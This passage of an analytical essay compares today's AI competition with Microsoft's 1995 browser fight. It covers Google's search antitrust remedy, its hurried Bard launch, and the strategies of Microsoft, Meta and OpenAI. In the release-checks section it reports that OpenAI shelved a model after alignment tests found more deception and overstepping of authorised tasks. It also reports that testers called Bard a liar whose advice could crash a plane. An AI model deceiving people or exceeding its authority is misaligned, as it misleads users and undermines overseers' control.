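Slower growth in ad clicks may also be a warning. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the price of each click rose 4%. Together, these third-quarter increases account for the 12%. If searches are growing faster while ad clicks are growing more slowly, Google is getting fewer additional ad clicks from each additional search. This would happen if more people found their answers without clicking,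 although one quarter is thin evidence.

The cost of producing AI answers has become less of an obstacle for Google. Pichai said in July that an AI Mode response cost less than at any time since launch, though he gave no figure. Google can also sell the new technology directly, which Microsoft never managed to do with its free browser. Revenue from Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power and AI models, doubled in a year to $30.71 billion in the third quarter. The costs are also large, and Alphabet's filing for the quarter lists $1.08 trillion of future commitments across the whole company.

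### The search antitrust remedy

Google turned to AI while it was losing an antitrust case about search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, in part by paying Apple and others to make it their default search engine. In September 2025 he allowed Google to keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement, but barred it from demanding exclusivity and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. The remedies last six years, and in December 2025 Mehta limited default contracts to one year each.

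Google had argued that rules for its AI products should be narrower, because the original ruling was not about them. Mehta generally disagreed, and the judgment covers Gemini and its successors, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains. Google may therefore pay a phone maker to preinstall Gemini, but not to keep ChatGPT off the phone.

AI also made drastic measures seem less necessary to Mehta, because he expected companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to take some of Google's search business. Critics writing in ProMarket object that Google can build Gemini into its own products, including its home page. The limits on exclusive contracts do little to prevent this integration, which is the closest parallel to Microsoft's decision to build its browser into Windows.

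The American Economic Liberties Project, a campaign group, wants a complete ban on payments for default placement. Its *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) accuses Google of using the tactic behind its search monopoly to dominate AI, and cites a January 2026 agreement in which Apple agreed to base its own AI models on Gemini. Google's payments to Samsung support the accusation better, because Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google.

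Both sides have appealed. In May 2026 Google asked the court to throw out the monopoly ruling itself (PPC Land, 2026). The federal government and the states replied in July that Mehta had never determined whether a ban on payments was necessary, and warned that "a competitive window may close" (MLex, 2026). Without a ban, the states say, Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of past misconduct (quoted in Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

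The court had not scheduled oral argument when the government filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) on 21 October. The two sides had jointly asked for a date as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

The appeal is before the same court that ruled in the Microsoft case in 2001, years after Netscape had lost the browser market. In Google's case, a judge imposed limits while the companies were still competing for users.

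### Release checks after the code red

Google sped up its reviews and accepted more risk. The January 2023 Times report described an internal presentation about a "Green Lane" that pushed the employees who check whether products are fair and ethical to approve AI projects sooner. Google also planned to reconsider how much risk it would accept in a release.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), an April Bloomberg article republished by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former Google employees. One employee who tested Bard, Google's chatbot, called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February an employee wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," and many colleagues agreed. The next month Jen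 Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard unready and potentially harmful, according to Digital Trends. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders had approved a limited, experimental launch.

The article relies heavily on people who objected to the launch, but Gennai did not dispute that Google went ahead with it after an unfavourable review. Later that March, more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in work on advanced AI, and Pichai would not commit to one, as Mollman (2023) reported.

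Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, again using the word "experimental". About three weeks later, it published the model card, which summarises the model's safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to be open about such testing.

Competition does not always lead a company to release a model, however. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

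OpenAI had less to lose by waiting than Google did in early 2023, when Google was deciding about Bard and had no public chatbot. OpenAI already had a leading model on the market, GPT-6 Astra, and released another, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The faults also differed, since a model that exceeds its authority can do damage that a chatbot that gets facts wrong cannot. Still, OpenAI gave up a finished model and a release date because of its own tests.

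## What other companies' turns to AI show about competition among AI labs

The 1995 history suggests that a late incumbent can catch up in quality, that being the default product outweighs a modest gap in quality, that the old business eventually regains control, and that an incumbent can cut off an entrant's access to users or money. Three cases besides Google's recovery help test these claims. Microsoft built its AI products on an investment in OpenAI, Meta reorganised its AI research in 2025, and OpenAI declared its own code red that December in response to Google.

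### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the comparison himself when he told Bloomberg in August 2023, "The Bill memo in 1995, it does feel like that to me" (Robison, 2023, *By invoking the legendary 1995 ‘tidal wave’ memo*). He added that AI's real impact, unlike the internet's in 1995, was still unknown.

Nadella was in a better position than Gates had been, because Microsoft already had a stake in the leading entrant. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed $13 billion (Kahn 2026, *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race*). In return, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, sold as Copilot, and was the only cloud provider that could offer the models.

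In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Nadella only minutes before announcing it. Altman returned within five days, but Nadella wanted a hedge. In March 2024 Microsoft spent $650 million to hire DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and his start-up's technical staff, and to license the start-up's technology. Suleyman's job was to build frontier models, those among the most capable at the time, and to win users for the Copilot chatbot. Two years later Nadella merged the consumer and business Copilot teams under another executive and left Suleyman responsible for the models. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) reported that Microsoft expected capital spending of about $170 billion for the year, nearly double the $88.2 billion it spent in fiscal 2025.

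Meta's turn began after developers received its Llama 4 models poorly in April 2025. In June it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered researchers at rival labs enormous pay packages, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from its other AI teams. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Fortune reported in October that Meta planned capital spending of up to $145 billion for the year.

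OpenAI declared a code red on 1 December 2025 in response to Gemini 3. In a memo reported by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, Altman told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. He postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. The downside was therefore mostly a short delay. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, ten days after the code red and began testing advertisements in February.

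### Catching up in quality

As of December 2026, the leading public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, while the research group Epoch AI found the two roughly level. Google's Gemini 4 had led one index weeks earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI are new entrants, and Google is the only incumbent that has caught up with them.

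Microsoft's own models are a poor test of whether the others could have done the same, because its contract with OpenAI barred it from training models above a certain size. The first general-purpose language model that Suleyman's team tested publicly, in August 2025, ranked low on the leaderboards. OpenAI's restructuring that autumn removed the limit. In May 2026, Suleyman told Kahn that Microsoft would need two to three years to catch up with the top labs.

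By October Nadella was describing a more modest goal. According to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Microsoft wanted to match leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. It already does something similar on narrow tasks. In July, Microsoft (2026) said that one of its small models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks and cost much less to run. Microsoft is therefore aiming this time to follow slightly behind and more cheaply, rather than to be a strong second.

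Meta is better evidence against the claim. No contract restricted it, it had been releasing language models since 2023, and it could pay for almost any researcher or chip it wanted. Eighteen months after the reorganisation, it is still not among the leaders. In a survey reported by American Bazaar, 50.7% of Meta employees named Claude as their preferred model and 8.2% said they used Meta AI. Google needed at least 28 months, so Meta may still catch up. But Google started with the inventors of the transformer and two established laboratories, and Meta's experience suggests that urgency and money do not easily make up for the lack of them.

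### What Copilot gained from Windows and Office

Microsoft's Copilot chatbot stalled at about 20 million weekly users in 2025 while ChatGPT was on its way to 900 million, even though Copilot was ideally placed to benefit from default distribution. It ships with Windows and Office, and until late 2025 it ran only on OpenAI's models, so any difference in quality from ChatGPT lay mostly in the product built around the model.

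Microsoft got more people to notice Copilot. Morning Consult's *Microsoft Copilot Is at a Make-or-Break Moment* (2026) found in May that 57% of American AI users had heard of it, four points more than in January, but the share using it each month stayed at 21%. Of the people who knew about Copilot, 36% used it monthly, compared with about 57% for ChatGPT and Gemini. Gemini also comes preinstalled on many devices, so preinstallation can't explain the gap between it and Copilot. Among people with postgraduate degrees, monthly use of Copilot fell from 37% to 22%, although figures for small groups fluctuate.

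Amazon had already learned that being the default assistant on a device can be worth little. It sold hundreds of millions of devices with its Alexa assistant, but most owners used them to set alarms, check the weather or play music, according to *Parallel Bets, Microsoft, and AI Strategies*, a 2023 essay by the investor Matthew Ball.

Copilot looks stronger in large companies. In a July survey, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) found that 73% of American companies with at least 5,000 employees had approved or used Copilot, ahead of Gemini at 47%, ChatGPT Enterprise at 44% and Claude at 20%. But a company can approve a tool that its employees rarely use. TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT suffer Firefox's fate* (2026) reported that Copilot accounted for only about 1% of the time people spent on AI tools at work, compared with 14.38% for Gemini and 8.56% for Claude. The 1% figure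 is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statistics and may miss people who use Copilot inside Word or Excel.

Paid subscriptions are a firmer measure. In the spring, about 20 million people had a paid Copilot subscription, fewer than 4.5% of Microsoft's 450 million office software customers. By July, Microsoft had sold more than 30 million. In October, it reported 470 million paid office subscriptions in total, which makes Copilot's share a little over 6%. Microsoft gave no new Copilot subscription count that month (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*), but said that daily users had increased more than fivefold in a year.

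The share is still low partly because of the price. Internet Explorer came free with Windows, but the full business version of Copilot has typically cost $30 per user a month, so someone has to approve the purchase even when a Copilot button appears on the screen by default.

Copilot's recent growth resembles Internet Explorer's in one respect: it followed an improvement in the product. Sales accelerated after Microsoft added Claude to Copilot, which business customers liked. But as in 1996, the timing makes it hard to tell how much of the growth came from the better product and how much from bundling. In the same months, Microsoft launched E7, which combines Copilot with its premium office and security software, and sold millions of subscriptions to it.

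Some evidence suggests that habits formed at work spread. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can’t Work Without* found that exposure at work raised adoption of Copilot, Gemini and Claude but seemed to have little effect on ChatGPT's popularity. Still, Microsoft's employees, who presumably have easy access to Copilot, slightly preferred Claude in the American Bazaar survey, by 34.8% to 32.2%. Anthropic reached the top of the rankings without owning an operating system, an office suite or a search engine. Default distribution seems to help a product that people already find useful, but it has not made up for much of a gap in usefulness.

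### Whether the old business regains control

Microsoft had trouble over the browser because its new and old businesses shared assets that were hard to divide, including its reputation. Its AI and older businesses share such assets too. In March 2026 Nadella praised OpenClaw, a free program that turns any AI model into an agent working continuously on a user's behalf, but said he could not release it because people would see it as "Microsoft launching a virus". An independent developer had no such reputation to protect. By July Microsoft had introduced an always-on agent built on OpenClaw, with the security controls that businesses expect, so its reputation had delayed it only by months.

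Microsoft's products also have to share its sales staff and computers. In October 2026 Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, reported weaker sales of some older office subscriptions and said Microsoft was still working out how to balance them with its newer AI products. Computing capacity has also been short, and a chip running Copilot cannot serve a cloud customer at the same time. Microsoft can address that shortage by buying more chips, whereas it cannot buy a reputation.

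So far Nadella has mostly settled these conflicts in favour of AI. He calls Copilot "the new OS for work", lets it use competitors' models and has begun charging for usage as well as per user, even though per-user pricing suited Office well. But he has also tied Copilot closely to Office, whose head sits on the Copilot leadership team. Office's managers have less reason to take back a product that already helps sell Office.

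The argument has been more open at Meta. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that two long-serving executives wanted Wang's group to use Facebook and Instagram data to improve the company's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. Google's Gemini app has been outside the search division since 2024.

Three years after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman delayed newer projects during the company's code red to defend its established business. This suggests that an entrant can take on an incumbent's priorities within a few years.

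None of this refutes the claim. Microsoft handed its browser back to the Windows division only when the browser seemed to be winning, and neither Microsoft nor Meta has reached that point in AI. Google may have, but it still faces pressure from two strong competitors.

### Incumbents that fund entrants

In the 1990s Microsoft paid internet providers to drop Netscape, whereas incumbents in AI have invested in the entrants. Amazon announced a $1.25 billion investment in Anthropic in 2023, with terms allowing another $2.75 billion, and had raised its total to $8 billion by late 2024. Google invested several hundred million dollars in Anthropic and then committed $2 billion more in 2023. Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as well.

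Ball calls this kind of strategy "parallel bets", and Microsoft used it long before the internet memo. During the 1980s the company kept developing MS-DOS, started Windows, worked with IBM on OS/2, sold its own version of Unix and bought 20% of the largest seller of Unix for PCs. Several of these products competed with one another. Microsoft preferred Windows, but it would still have had a place in the market if one of the others had won.

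Ball thinks the strategy suits a company that has plenty of cash and must win a market that its assets fit well, though perhaps they are not yet organised correctly. The market should be changing fast, with many uncertainties and competitors, and much of the progress should be happening out of sight. Large technology companies met all these conditions in 2023, and most still hold, though progress has become somewhat easier to see because the leading companies release models every few months.

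The strategy also has drawbacks. A company spends more in total but less on each bet, its staff get mixed signals, and teams resent their employer funding an outside rival. Microsoft has had such problems. By December 2022 OpenAI's 250 people had overtaken Microsoft's far larger research division, and Nadella demanded to know why Microsoft had a research division at all. Later OpenAI pitched its models to the same businesses that were buying Copilot. Ball also argues that a company must eventually drop most of its bets, as Microsoft did after Windows 3.0 succeeded in 1990. Microsoft has not done so in AI, where its cloud customers can choose among more than 11,000 models.

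An incumbent that owns part of an entrant has little reason to deprive it of money. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in one quarter. It also sells computing to entrants, and companies that build frontier models provided a little over 10% of its $214 billion cloud revenue in the year to June 2026, or more than $21 billion.

Future business depends on them even more. Microsoft's contracted but undelivered sales to businesses grew 84% in that year to $678 billion, but only 25% without OpenAI. Even if none of the previous year's total of about $368 billion came from OpenAI, 25% growth would bring the rest to about $461 billion. That leaves at least $217 billion for OpenAI, almost a third of the total. Nadella seems uneasy about this. Millward reported that in October he told analysts that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" was not a business.

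The entrants are still vulnerable because they cannot train or run their models without computing power. OpenAI and Microsoft fought over capacity while Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply it. But OpenAI can now buy from other cloud providers, and Anthropic has three incumbents as investors, so one company acting alone would find it difficult to cut off either lab's computing. The incumbents also are not blocking the entrants from reaching customers, since Microsoft offers Claude to Copilot users.

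### Objections to the comparison

The cases are few, and people chose them because they are famous. The AI cases are also not independent of one another, because Google's success caused OpenAI's emergency. Microsoft's response to the iPhone is a less flattering precedent than its response to the internet. When Apple announced the phone in 2007, Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, laughed at its price and its lack of a keyboard. Microsoft had cash, software developers and years of experience with phones, but its new phone system did not arrive until 2010, which was too late. A writer who compared AI with 2007 instead of 1995 would expect incumbents to lose.

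Switching models is also easier than switching platforms was, because many AI models accept the same plain-language instructions. The number of Microsoft customers building with models from more than one provider increased fivefold in the first half of 2026. Copilot now chooses among models automatically for 90% of queries. Of the largest companies in Morning Consult's July survey, only 27% had a single main AI platform, and 36% said they might replace a main platform within a year. Consumers, however, may be becoming less inclined to switch. The share who said they were happy with the AI they already used rose 4.3 points between January and May.

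Competing in AI takes far more capital than competing in internet software did in the 1990s. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital projects in the three months to September 2026, more than seven times its sales for the whole year of Gates's memo, before adjusting for inflation. This need for capital favours incumbents with large profits and helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic accepted money from competitors, which Netscape never had to do.

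AI has had no single standard to win of the kind that worried Gates in 1995, and the lead has changed repeatedly. OpenAI was far ahead in 2023, Claude often topped the rankings by early 2025, and Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI that November. A company that misses a generation of models gets another chance to catch up, but it may be behind again a few months later.

A lasting standard could still emerge in the software around the models, such as the systems that store a company's data and control what its agents may do. Microsoft is betting on this. Gates feared that Netscape would make operating systems interchangeable, and Nadella now hopes to do the same to AI models, telling investors that "every model is substitutable". OpenAI and Anthropic are building their own versions of this software. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that can operate Excel and PowerPoint for the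 user. If people give their instructions to the agent, they may care less about which company's spreadsheet program it uses, much as Gates feared that browsers would make people care less about Windows.

### Gates's view in 2026

Gates once made the comparison too. In *The Age of AI Has Begun*, he called AI as fundamental as the microprocessor, the PC, the internet and the mobile phone, as PC Gamer reported in *Bill Gates says the AI revolution is as fundamental*. By December 2026 he no longer thought the comparison useful. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he described the argument that AI's effect on society would be like that of PCs and the internet, and neither radical nor rapid, and wrote, "That analogy is totally misleading." At an Axios conference on 3 December, he said that any analogy to PCs, the internet or railroads "doesn't apply", according to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates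 warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits*.

Gates's objection to using the internet as a guide to what AI will do to society concerns work and the speed of change. He argued in August that earlier technologies spread over generations and created new jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can replace the thought itself (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*). He was not addressing how companies compete over AI, so his objection leaves open whether Microsoft's experience with Netscape is a useful guide to that competition.
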